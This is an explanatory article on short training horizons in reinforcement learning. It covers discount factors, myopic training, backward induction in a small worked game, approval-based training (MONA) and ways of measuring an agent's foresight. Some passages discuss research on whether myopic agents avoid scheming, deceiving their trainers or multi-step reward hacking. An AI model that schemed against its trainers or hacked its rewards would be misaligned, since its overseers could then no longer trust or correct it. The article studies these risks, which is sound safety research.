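# Short training horizons: whether agents trained on them foresee later consequences, and what that means for safety

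## Training horizons, foresight and backward induction

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then change, partly in response, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number its designers use to score how well things are going. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The training algorithm gradually changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Engineers train game-playing programs and robots this way, and most current chatbots are partly trained this way too. Reward often comes late, which makes training harder. A chess program, for example, wins or loses at the end of the game, and the algorithm has to determine how much credit or blame to give a move made thirty turns earlier.

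The designers choose how far back the credit goes. If it goes back only a step or two, training never links an action to its later consequences, so one would expect the agent to do badly wherever a tempting early move backfires. AI safety researchers are also interested in such agents because an agent that ignores distant consequences might not scheme to bring them about.

### Episode, discount factor and training horizon

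An episode is one run of a task in training, after which no reward flows back to earlier actions. It might be a game of chess, or one conversation between a chatbot and a user. Within the episode, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with the later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1, a reward in the last step counts as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and at γ = 0.5 it keeps about 0.1 per cent. At γ = 0, only r₀ counts.

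The training horizon, sometimes called the optimisation horizon, is the number of steps after an action over which rewards can still affect how training reinforces that action. Designers can shorten it by ending episodes sooner or by lowering the discount factor, γ. A penalty that would come after the end of an episode has no influence on training, however large it is. A discount factor between 0 and 1 only reduces the weight of later rewards, so a large enough penalty still has an effect. The horizon of a discounted agent is therefore approximate. It is usually given as 1/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an endless stream of one-point rewards, which comes to 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. How high γ must be before an agent finds the right move depends on the sizes and delays of the rewards in the game.

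Myopic training is training in which only reward that arrives at once or within a few steps reinforces an action. Its purest form is γ = 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of that name, set this form beside ordinary reinforcement learning. In slightly simplified notation, the two objectives are:

- ordinary: choose the action a that maximises r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]
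- myopic: choose the action a that maximises r(s, a)

The current state is s, the next state is s′, and E denotes an expected value. The continuation value, v(s′), is the total reward an agent can expect from the next step onward, given how everyone will play (discounted if γ is below 1). Ordinary training encourages agents to look ahead because its objective includes v. Without v, an agent that foresees the future perfectly scores the same as one that foresees nothing, provided both judge the immediate reward correctly.

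In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit that the designers have chosen to call an episode, and at the end of which they give reward. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. The definition given above, which requires that no reward flows back across the boundary, follows the incentivized meaning. An incentivized episode can't be longer than the whole training run. If training starts in January and stops in July, no update can have responded to anything that happened in August. Within that limit, the episode's length depends on the training algorithm. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Even if the designers call each day an episode, the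 algorithm determines whether training pushes the agent to give the points away.

Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but this training also rewards them for computation that helps several tokens later. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, computation at an early position also feeds into the predictions at later positions. Carlsmith points out that it would therefore be misleading to treat each token as a separate episode and infer that training puts no pressure on the model to think further ahead.

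### Signal, behaviour and internal planning

The training horizon describes how the algorithm updates the policy. It does not determine whether, or how far ahead, the agent's choices take account of later consequences. An agent whose choices do not is called myopic. It also does not determine how far ahead the model plans internally, by representing future steps and using them to choose the present one. People often infer one of these three properties from another, but such inferences are not reliable in any direction.

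A model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes could learn exactly that goal. Carlsmith notes that it could also learn to maximise gold coins over all time, and might do just as well in training, since collecting more coins in the first ten minutes serves both goals. The rewards alone may then favour neither goal. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years away, yet some people do care about such effects. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a forum post that collects arguments of this kind, adds that training might even lean towards the longer goal, because "collect stamps" is simpler to specify than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today" and training may favour simple goals. The gold-coin argument doesn't depend on this conjecture about what neural networks learn easily, because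 it claims only that the longer goal could survive training.

Designers can also deliberately produce far-reaching behaviour from a short horizon by using an approval reward, which an overseer sets by forecasting how useful an action will be, not by observing its results. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that adds one feature to a company's software in each episode. A programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it will bring in. To score well, the AI may learn to make the same estimate and choose features accordingly. It would then be working towards user growth months away, even though it received each reward within the episode.

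Behaviour is an equally poor guide to planning. A chess program with a memorised opening plays moves whose purpose becomes clear ten moves later, without calculating anything. Conversely, Farquhar and colleagues observe that an agent under myopic optimisation may know how to set up an undetectable trick for later and still not do it, because the return from a future action carries no weight in its present choice. So an agent that takes an immediate reward and suffers a larger loss later may have failed to foresee the loss, or may have foreseen it and given it no weight.

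Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguish myopic training from "myopic cognition". Their goal is myopic cognition, which they think myopic training might produce but does not guarantee. They concede that nobody can yet say precisely what myopic cognition is. In their test case, an agent can press a button to get 1 point in the current episode and lose 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, so one that refrains appears to be looking ahead.

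In a variant, the 10-point penalty falls on every time step after the thousandth, and the agent does not know which step it is in. If it assigns probability p to already being past the thousandth step, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10p, which is negative once p exceeds 10 per cent. The agent then refrains from pressing to protect its reward in the present step, but an observer who saw only the refusal could easily credit it with foresight.

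Part of the confusion arises because authors use "myopic" to describe different things. Farquhar and colleagues apply it to an optimisation process that counts only immediate or near-term reward. In *Non-myopia stories*, a model is myopic if it cares only about the current episode, which may run to hundreds of steps. Xu and Hubinger define one class of myopic agents by a "time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0, though an economist would take the phrase to mean the opposite, that all times have equal weight. It is simplest to use "myopic training" for the process and "myopic agent" for the behaviour, and to treat the link between them as an open question.

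### A game solved from the end

Telling whether an agent considered later consequences requires knowing what it would have played if it had. In finite games where every player sees every move, backward induction determines this by finding the best last move, then the best move before it given that the last will follow, and so on back to the start.

A small game, which can play out in five ways, shows the method. Player 1 moves first, choosing between Grab, which immediately gives them 3 points, and Share, which immediately gives them 1. After Grab, player 2 chooses between Punish, which takes 4 points from player 1 and gives 1 to player 2, and Ignore, which changes neither score. After Share, player 2 chooses between Stop, which gives 1 point to player 2 and ends the game, and Invest, which gives no points but lets player 1 make the last move. Player 1 then chooses between Split, which gives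 3 points to player 1 and 2 to player 2, and Keep, which gives 2 to player 1 and none to player 2.

| Moves | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Grab, Punish | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 |
| Grab, Ignore | 3 | 0 |
| Share, Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Share, Invest, Split | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 |
| Share, Invest, Keep | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |

Backward induction starts with player 1's choice between Split and Keep. Player 1 gets 3 from Split and 2 from Keep, and so splits. Player 2 can work this out in advance, so player 2 expects 2 from Invest and 1 from Stop, and invests. After Grab, player 2 gets 1 from Punish and nothing from Ignore, and so punishes. For player 1's opening move, Grab therefore brings 3 immediately and −4 later, a total of −1, while Share brings 1 immediately and 3 later, a total of 4. Player 1 shares, player 2 invests, and player 1 splits, which gives player 1 a total of 4 and player 2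 a total of 2.

The full solution also includes what player 2 would do after Grab, although Grab never happens. Game theorists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that is optimal for each player from every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. This requirement rules out empty threats. Player 2's threat to punish is believable because player 2 does better by punishing than by ignoring.

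If player 1 counts only immediate reward, it chooses Grab, which brings 3, over Share, which brings 1. Player 2 then punishes, leaving player 1 with −1, which is 5 points worse than the solution. Player 2 also does worse, finishing with 1 instead of 2. The punishment increases player 1's loss, but grabbing would be a mistake even without it. Against a player 2 who ignored every Grab and invested after every Share, grabbing would bring 3 and sharing 4.

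An agent that counts only immediate reward still gets two of the game's four decisions right. At the last move it correctly picks Split, which gives it 3 points rather than 2. As player 2, it correctly punishes after Grab, but after Share it takes the certain point from Stop and misses the 2 points from investing. A test built only from decisions like the two it gets right could not distinguish a myopic agent from a far-sighted one.

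The solution also depends on an assumption about the other player. Suppose that player 2 always stops after Share and punishes Grab with probability q. Sharing is then worth 1 and grabbing is worth 3 − 4q on average, so Grab is the better move whenever q is below one half. An agent that grabs against such an opponent may have looked ahead correctly. So when researchers score an agent's play against backward induction, it matters which opponent the agent trained against or expects to meet.

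### What training does with the game

Suppose an agent learns to play as player 1 over many rounds against a player 2 who follows the solution. With γ = 1, opening with Grab earns a return of −1, while opening with Share earns 4, or 3 if the agent has not yet learned to split. Share earns more in both cases, so the agent learns to open with Share, which is also the move that backward induction gives. To learn this, the agent only needs to average its returns over many rounds. It does not need to reason backward or represent player 2.

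With γ = 0, the credit in every round is 3 for Grab and 1 for Share. The agent loses 4 points each time it grabs, but that loss is never counted against the grab that provoked it, so more training reinforces the agent's mistaken preference for Grab.

This result depends on what counts as a step. The example treats each move by either player as a separate step, but many training set-ups include the opponent's reply in the environment's response to the agent's action. The 4-point loss would then arrive in the same step as Grab, so Grab would score −1 and sharing would score 1, and an agent with γ = 0 would share. It would still ignore the 3 points from Split, which are part of the reason to share. Farquhar and colleagues end a step at a reward, or at a response from the environment that the policy could take into account, which puts the punishment after the step in which player 1 grabs. A claim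 that an agent has "a horizon of one" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention its designers used.

An approval reward can lead an agent with γ = 0 to choose Share. Suppose that an overseer who understands the game adds a forecast of −4 to the reward for Grab, because punishment will follow, and +3 to the reward for Share, because the investment will pay off. The totals are then −1 for Grab and 4 for Share, so the agent shares. MONA works this way, with the agent maximising only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues require that the approval not depend on the observed consequences of the action, so the foresight has to come from the overseer. If the overseer wrongly expects player 2 to ignore a Grab and to stop after a Share, both forecasts are 0, and the agent grabs.

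The safety interest in short horizons began with approval of this sort. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, proposed an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after long thought and takes the action with the highest expected rating, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. Christiano accepted that such an agent would miss good moves that the overseer could not recognise, but expected small errors in its design to make it ineffectual rather than hostile. Between 2019 and 2021, contributors to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, discussed the broader property, which they called myopia. One hope, which Xu and Hubinger set out and then partly undermined, was that an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later would have no motive to deceive its trainers, because deception requires that trade. Whether short horizons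 do lower the risk remains in dispute.

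## Theory: when a short horizon leads to the wrong move

Suppose that an episode lasts T steps, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on following an action. Between ordinary training and purely myopic training lies an objective that adds up the first M rewards and ignores the rest:

- full horizon: maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], adding rewards to the end of the episode
- M-step: maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], stopping after M rewards
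- one-step: maximise E[r₀]

M = 1 gives the one-step objective, and M = T gives the full objective. Each example below varies either M or γ and keeps the other at its full value.

Ignoring later rewards harms an agent only when they would have changed its choice. Suppose a tempting action has an immediate reward higher by Δr, and a patient action has a continuation value higher by Δv. A one-step agent picks the tempting action whenever Δr > 0, but the patient action has the higher total whenever Δv > Δr. The agent therefore errs exactly when 0 < Δr < Δv, and its regret is then Δv − Δr. With more than two actions, it errs when the action with the highest immediate reward does not also have the highest sum of immediate reward and continuation value.

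In the Grab/Share game, Δr is 3 − 1 = 2. The continuation values are −4 after Grab and 3 after Share, so Δv is 7 and the regret is 5. If both moves had led to the same later total, however large, the one-step agent would have lost nothing by ignoring it. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for features of an environment that limit the loss from a short horizon when the agent's model of the environment is accurate. One such feature is a value function that varies little from state to state, because Δv is then always small and the agent can't lose much by making a short-sighted choice.

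### Discount thresholds in the Grab/Share game

As before, each move by either player counts as one step. Suppose first that only player 1 discounts, while player 2 plays the backward-induction solution. Grab brings 3 at once and −4 a step later, so player 1 values it at 3 − 4γ. Share brings 1 at once and 3 two steps later, so its value is 1 + 3γ². Player 1 grabs when

3 − 4γ > 1 + 3γ², or equivalently 3γ² + 4γ − 2 < 0,

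which holds for γ below (√40 − 4)/6, or about 0.39.

If the punishment took 40 points instead of 4, player 1 would share at any γ above about 0.05. If it took 4 points but came ten steps after the grab, the threshold would rise to about 0.76. With a fixed cut-off instead of a discount factor, a two-step horizon is enough to make player 1 share in the original game, because Grab totals −1 and Share totals 1 even though the 3 points from Split fall outside the horizon.

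If player 2 also discounts, it still punishes Grab at any γ, because punishing earns it a point immediately. After Share, stopping is worth 1 to player 2 and investing is worth 2γ, so it invests only if its own γ is above 0.5. If player 2 stops, sharing is worth 1 to player 1, so grabbing is better when 3 − 4γ > 1, which means player 1's γ is below 0.5. Player 1's threshold therefore rises from 0.39 to 0.5 if both players have the same discount factor.

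| Player 1's γ | Value of Grab | Value of Share if player 2 invests | Value of Share if player 2 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 1 |

At γ = 0.45, player 1 shares with a patient player 2 and grabs from an impatient one. Two experimenters could therefore train player 1 in the same way and report opposite results because they chose different opponents. The opponent also affects how much player 1 loses by mistakenly grabbing instead of sharing. In undiscounted points, player 1 loses 5 against a patient player 2 but only 2 against an impatient one, because sharing would have brought just 1.

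Larger problems also have thresholds, which can be abrupt. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents on tasks that require gathering information before committing to an answer. One plans only for reward, and the other also values information. At γ = 0.9 the two agents behaved identically in a diagnosis task and in a bandit task, where the agent chooses among options with unknown payoffs. At γ = 0.99 the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on diagnosis and 22 on the bandit. The change came somewhere between γ = 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to horizons of 20 and 100 steps by the 1/(1 − γ) rule. In another task, which requires only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ. Because these agents were planners, the results concern how much foresight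 the tasks require and don't show what training produces.

### Why a longer horizon can do worse

One might expect each extra step of horizon to bring an agent closer to the best play. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample, a three-step episode in which only the first action, up or down, makes any difference. An agent that counts one step goes up and finishes with 91 points, the most available. An agent that counts two steps goes down and finishes with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path, for example, would give these totals:

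| Steps counted | Value of up | Value of down | Choice | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | up | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | down | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | up | 91 |

The one-step agent succeeds only because the path with the better start happens to have the better end. Perfect optimisation over all T steps is guaranteed to do at least as well as optimisation over any shorter horizon, but no shorter horizon has such a guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same kind of luck makes it hard to prove that short horizons prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent that looks M steps ahead could carry out a longer hack by accident if setting it up happens to earn high reward within M steps. They think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but this is an unproven judgement about which environments are likely.

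The preferred choice can keep changing however long the horizon gets. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), on long-term planning of energy systems, adapts an old example with two options. The cost of one rises steadily each year, while the cost of the other alternates between a fixed amount above it and the same amount below it. Without discounting, the cheaper option keeps switching indefinitely as the planner extends the horizon. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year stops the switching after about 17 years, because later differences become too small to change which total is lower.

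Operations researchers use the term "forecast horizon" for a planning window that is long enough. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines it for energy storage, where a battery operator might have to commit to a schedule for the next 24 hours while planning over a longer window. That window is a forecast horizon if no prices after its end could change the best schedule for those 24 hours. Any longer window then qualifies too, so extending the window further cannot make today's decision worse. In the 91-point example, no window shorter than the full three steps would qualify, because the last reward is big enough to outweigh the earlier ones.

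Another problem arises if the window moves with the agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment in which the agent can either wait or collect a single reward, which grows with each step it waits: 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. An agent that plans two steps ahead waits, because collecting at the next step is better than collecting now. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent that looks only one step ahead would take the 1/2 immediately. An agent with γ = 0.9 values collecting after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it waits two steps, collects 3/4, and never has reason to change its plan.

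Lattimore and Hutter prove that geometric discounting (weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on) is the only discount scheme based solely on delay that never leads an agent to revise its plan in this way. A fixed end date also keeps plans consistent, but its weights depend on the agent's age as well as the delay. The problem can therefore arise when the window always extends M steps from the present, but ending episodes sooner does not create it. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and seldom have this problem, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

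The endless waiting also depends on the agent wrongly expecting to carry out its plan. Training with two-step credit instead scores waiting by what the policy actually does next. If the policy always waits, waiting earns nothing and collecting earns at least 1/2, so training would push the policy towards collecting. A two-step planner may therefore behave quite differently from a policy that learned from two-step rewards.

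### When one step is enough

One-step choice is optimal if the reward already contains the continuation value. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for the approval rewards in MONA, their training method. In their Theorem C.3, the overseer's approval for an action equals E[v*(s′)], the expected value of the next state if an optimal policy takes over from there. The myopic agent then chooses the action that maximises

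r(s, a) + E[v*(s′)].

An optimal full-horizon agent maximises the same expression in every state, so the two agents play equally well. This happened in the Grab/Share game when an overseer who understood the game added −4 to Grab and 3 to Share. An overseer who could calculate v* exactly would already know how to solve the task.

Theorem C.4 requires less of the overseer. The approval now equals E[v_π(s′)], the expected value of the next state if an expert π takes over, and the expert need not be optimal. By the theorem, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. To see why, suppose the agent makes one choice and the expert makes all the later ones. The agent picks the action with the highest value under this arrangement, so the result can't be worse than if the expert had made that choice too. The same argument applies to each later choice in turn, until the agent has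 made them all.

Suppose that an expert playing as player 1 shares but then mistakenly chooses Keep, and that player 2 always invests after Share. The expert scores 1 + 2 = 3. The agent receives an approval of 2 for Share, so Share is worth 3 and Grab −1, and the agent shares. At the last move, Split gives 3 and Keep gives 2, so the agent splits and scores 4 in total. But the theorem does not guarantee the best play. If Keep gave player 1 −3 points and the expert would still choose it, the approval for Share would be −3 and its total value −2. The expert's mistake at the last move would then lead the agent to grab at the first move for −1, although sharing and then splitting would have given it 4.

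Both proofs assume exact values, perfect optimisation and an environment that stays the same. In a game, the last assumption means player 2 must not adapt to player 1's new policy. Exact values are rare in practice. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds the next few rewards to a learned estimate of all later rewards. If the estimate were perfect, planning one step ahead would be enough. In a simulated navigation task, planning five steps ahead clearly beat planning one step ahead, but planning nine steps ahead ended up no better than five.

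Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked how much lookahead common training environments require. They took 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and simple mazes, and calculated exactly what each action is worth if the agent acts randomly afterwards. In 104 of them, an agent that always takes the action with the highest such value plays optimally. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

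Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm on this finding. It tries every sequence of k actions, plays m random continuations from the end of each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. The effective horizon combines k and m into roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively if random play can evaluate the rest. With A actions available at each of T steps, the worst-case amount of experience needed to find an optimal policy grows like Aᵀ. They prove a bound that is exponential only in the effective horizon, which is far shorter than T in most of their environments.

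Even at k = 1, the random continuations run to the end of the episode and include all the later rewards, so this result doesn't show that one-step rewards usually suffice. In the Grab/Share game against a player 2 who follows the solution, a player 1 who shares and then picks at random between Split and Keep averages 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, compared with −1 for Grab. The algorithm would therefore share at k = 1, while an agent with γ = 0 grabs. The "effective planning window", which Laidlaw and colleagues take from earlier work, is closer to a training horizon. It is the number of steps of reward an agent must count to choose correctly, which is two in this game.

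### Short horizons and inaccurate models

So far, the shorter horizon has done better only by luck or with help from the reward. It can also do better more systematically, when an agent plans with a model of the world estimated from limited data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning with a smaller γ than the true one can then produce a better policy, even when judged by the true γ.

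Their explanation resembles the warning against fitting a complicated curve to a few points. A planner searches for the policy that scores best in its model. The more policies that could come out best, the greater the chance that the winner ranks first because of an error in the model. Lowering γ reduces the number of candidates, and at γ = 0 the planner takes the highest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts about later states. Their bound on the loss therefore combines a term for ignoring the future, which grows as γ falls, and a term for errors in the model, which shrinks as γ falls or as data accumulate. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that the number of candidate policies grows gradually with γ, which makes adjusting γ a useful way to control these errors. Intermediate values of γ work best, and the best value rises as the model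 improves.

Later work has extended the result. Lefebvre and Durand's *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) finds that a shorter planning horizon may be especially useful when the agent sees only part of its situation. *HaM-World* (2026) tests planners that use a learned model and finds that longer planning is not always better, because prediction errors build up from step to step.

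This argument is about planning and applies only loosely to the training horizon. It also holds only if the future the agent ignores matters less than the errors it avoids. In the Grab/Share game, a planner with γ = 0.3 that correctly predicted the punishment and the payoff from sharing would still grab, however accurate the rest of its model was.

### Limited foresight in games

With one agent, the standard way to write the full-horizon solution is the Bellman equation,

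V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] },

where V(s) is the value of state s under optimal play. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that subgame perfection imposes the same requirement on strategies as the principle behind this equation, namely optimality from every point. Backward induction is then the same procedure as solving the Bellman equation from the last step to the first. The difference in a game is that V for one player depends on what the others will do. A learner that treats the other players as part of its environment can rely on the single-agent theory while their policies stay fixed, but not while they are learning too.

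Backward induction on the discounted payoffs still gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the discounted game. If both players have γ = 0.3, player 1 grabs in this equilibrium, and player 2's strategy is to punish a Grab and stop after a Share. Grabbing counts as a mistake only because the researcher scores the players by their undiscounted totals.

A fixed limit on foresight requires a different kind of solution. The economist Philippe Jehiel proposed one for repeated games in which two players alternate moves, and *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (2013) summarises it. Player 1 forecasts the next n₁ actions and player 2 forecasts the next n₂, with each forecast covering both players' actions. Each player chooses the action with the highest average payoff over the stretch it forecasts. In an (n₁, n₂)-solution, players must correctly forecast what follows the action they take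 and what would follow the actions they reject.

The Grab/Share game ends after at most three moves, so it falls outside Jehiel's class of games, but the same idea is easy to apply to it. Let a foresight of 1 cover only a player's current move, and a foresight of 2 cover the next move as well:

| Player 1's foresight | Player 2's foresight | Play | Totals (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Grab, Punish | −1, 1 |
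| 2 | 1 | Share, Stop | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Share, Invest, Split | 4, 2 |

If player 2 has a foresight of 1, player 1 can't get more than 1 point by looking further ahead. Player 1 would correctly predict that player 2 will stop, but couldn't prevent it.

It is unclear how short-sighted players would form correct forecasts, especially about moves that nobody makes. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (2015) starts from how people and programs play games such as chess, looking a few moves ahead and judging the positions they can see by a rule of thumb. Players also have beliefs about how far their opponents can see, how their opponents judge positions, and what their opponents believe. In the resulting solution, a player can deliberately exploit an opponent's short sight.

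### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the other player does, so a one-step agent always defects. If the game repeats without a fixed end, fear of retaliation can keep players cooperating if they give enough weight to later rounds.

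Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2.

At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, while at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Sustaining cooperation takes more patience when retaliation is milder. Under tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and be punished for only one round at a time. This yields more than steady cooperation unless γ is at least 2/3. Garrido-Merchán warns that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ =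 0.6 may have measured only the threshold at which cooperation becomes the better choice, not a property of the learning algorithm.

When γ is above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, but training may not reach it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every γ. In *AI4GCC*, a commentary on a simulated climate-negotiation contest, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) trained agents that could see only the outcome of the previous round. Agents trained against themselves soon defected all the time, although equilibria with higher payoffs existed. An agent trained against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent learned to cooperate.

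The threshold also disappears if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before it then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Full backward induction and pure myopia therefore lead to the same moves, so a match of known length between two such players doesn't reveal which reasoning they use. Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest drawing the length of the game at random. If each round is followed by another with probability p, then p reduces the weight of later rounds just as γ does, and grim trigger supports cooperation only if p × γ is at least 1/2. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the product is 0.45, so defecting gives the higher return.

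## Measuring play against the backward-induction solution

A test of foresight needs a game in which full backward induction and pure myopia lead to different moves. A prisoner's dilemma of known length is unsuitable because both lead to the same moves. The game must also be small enough to solve. Researchers work back from its end and calculate what each move is worth at each decision point if both players follow the solution afterwards. They then put the agent at every decision point, record its choice and compare it with these values.

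Researchers need to test an agent at every decision, including those it never reaches in complete games. For example, a player 1 who opens the Grab/Share game with Grab never gets to choose between Split and Keep. To test that choice, a researcher has to play Share and Invest on the players' behalf and then hand over to the agent. For a language model, the researcher can do this with a prompt that lists the moves so far. If an agent's choices vary between attempts, the researcher must test each decision many times and average the scores for that decision.

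### Scoring a one-step player

A player who counts only immediate reward scores as follows in the Grab/Share game. The values are the points the player making the move can still expect, and regret is the value of the best move minus the value of the move chosen.

| Decision point | Value of each move | Solution | One-step player | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's opening | Grab −1, Share 4 | Share | Grab | 5 |
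| Player 2, after Grab | Punish 1, Ignore 0 | Punish | Punish | 0 |
| Player 2, after Share | Stop 1, Invest 2 | Invest | Stop | 1 |
| Player 1, after Share and Invest | Split 3, Keep 2 | Split | Split | 0 |

The simplest measure is the share of moves that match the solution, which is 2 out of 4 for the one-step player. Tossing a coin at each decision would also give 2 out of 4 on average. Average regret, which takes account of how many points each mistake loses, is 1.5 points per decision for the one-step player and only 1 point for the coin. Neither measure shows that the one-step player is short-sighted. The evidence for that is that it errs at exactly those decisions where the immediate reward doesn't favour the correct move, so it makes sense to report these decisions separately from the others.

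The regret of 5 for Grab assumes that player 2 follows the solution. It measures how far the opening falls short of perfect play by both players, regardless of the actual opponent, so researchers can use it to compare agents that faced different opponents. Against another one-step player, who would stop after Share, the regret for Grab is only 2. This is how much more the agent could have gained against that opponent by choosing differently, so it is the better guide to whether an agent trained against one-step players has learned to play well against them.

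A third measure is the loss against an opponent who knows the agent's whole strategy and plays the best response to it. Suppose player 1 opens with Share but would choose Keep at the last move. Its regret is 0 at the opening and 1 at the last move. But a player 2 who knows about the Keep will stop after Share, and player 1 then finishes with 1 point, which is 3 fewer than in the solution and triples the loss from the mistake.

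Agents trained with a discount factor below 1 need two regret scores, one using that discount factor and one without discounting. An agent trained at γ = 0.3 against a player 2 who follows the solution should learn to grab, which gives it a discounted regret of 0 and an undiscounted regret of 5. Discounted regret tests whether training worked, and undiscounted regret measures how much reward the agent loses because of its short horizon. An agent with high regret on both has probably not finished learning.

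### Questions that don't require foresight

Because a one-step player gets half of the decisions right, a test can easily contain only questions that such a player answers correctly. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on economic reasoning, with separate categories for backward induction and subgame-perfect equilibrium. In its sample question on backward induction, Alice and Bob take turns for up to three rounds and receive points only at the end. Alice is at her last decision, where one move gives her 6 points and the other 3. In the sample question on subgame perfection, one player has offered the other $30 out of $100, and a rejection would leave both with nothing. A player who considers only the immediate reward takes the 6 points and the $30, and gets both questions right.

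Bob's decision in the game with Alice would test foresight. After Alice's first move, Bob can stop the game and get 3 points or let her move again. If he lets her move, she can choose 3 points for herself and 6 for Bob, or 6 for herself and 2 for Bob. He should stop, but he can work this out only by predicting her choice. Alice's opening move would be a weaker test, even though it comes earlier. Backward induction favours the branch worth 4 points to her over the one worth 2, but that branch also contains her highest possible payoff, so a player who just looks for the largest payoff would choose it too.

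### Estimating how far ahead an agent looks

Match rates and regret measure how well an agent plays. To estimate how far ahead it looks, researchers work out what a player with a foresight of one move would choose at every decision point, then a player with a foresight of two moves, and so on. They then find the depth that best fits the agent's choices. Real choices never fit perfectly, so the method also needs a model of error. A common one makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

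P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(b)), with the sum running over every available move b

Here U(a) is the value that a player with the given foresight would calculate for move a, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the player's choices depend on these values. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ rises it comes closer to always choosing the move with the highest U(a).

At λ = 1, a one-step player, who values Grab at 3 and Share at 1, grabs 88 per cent of the time. A player with full foresight values them at −1 and 4 and grabs 0.7 per cent of the time. A single Grab is therefore about 130 times as likely from the one-step player. Stopping after Share is much weaker evidence, since the one-step player does it 73 per cent of the time and the player with full foresight 27 per cent. The game is too short to measure foresight finely. A player who looks two moves ahead prefers the same move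 as a player with full foresight at all four decision points, so only the frequency of their mistakes could distinguish them.

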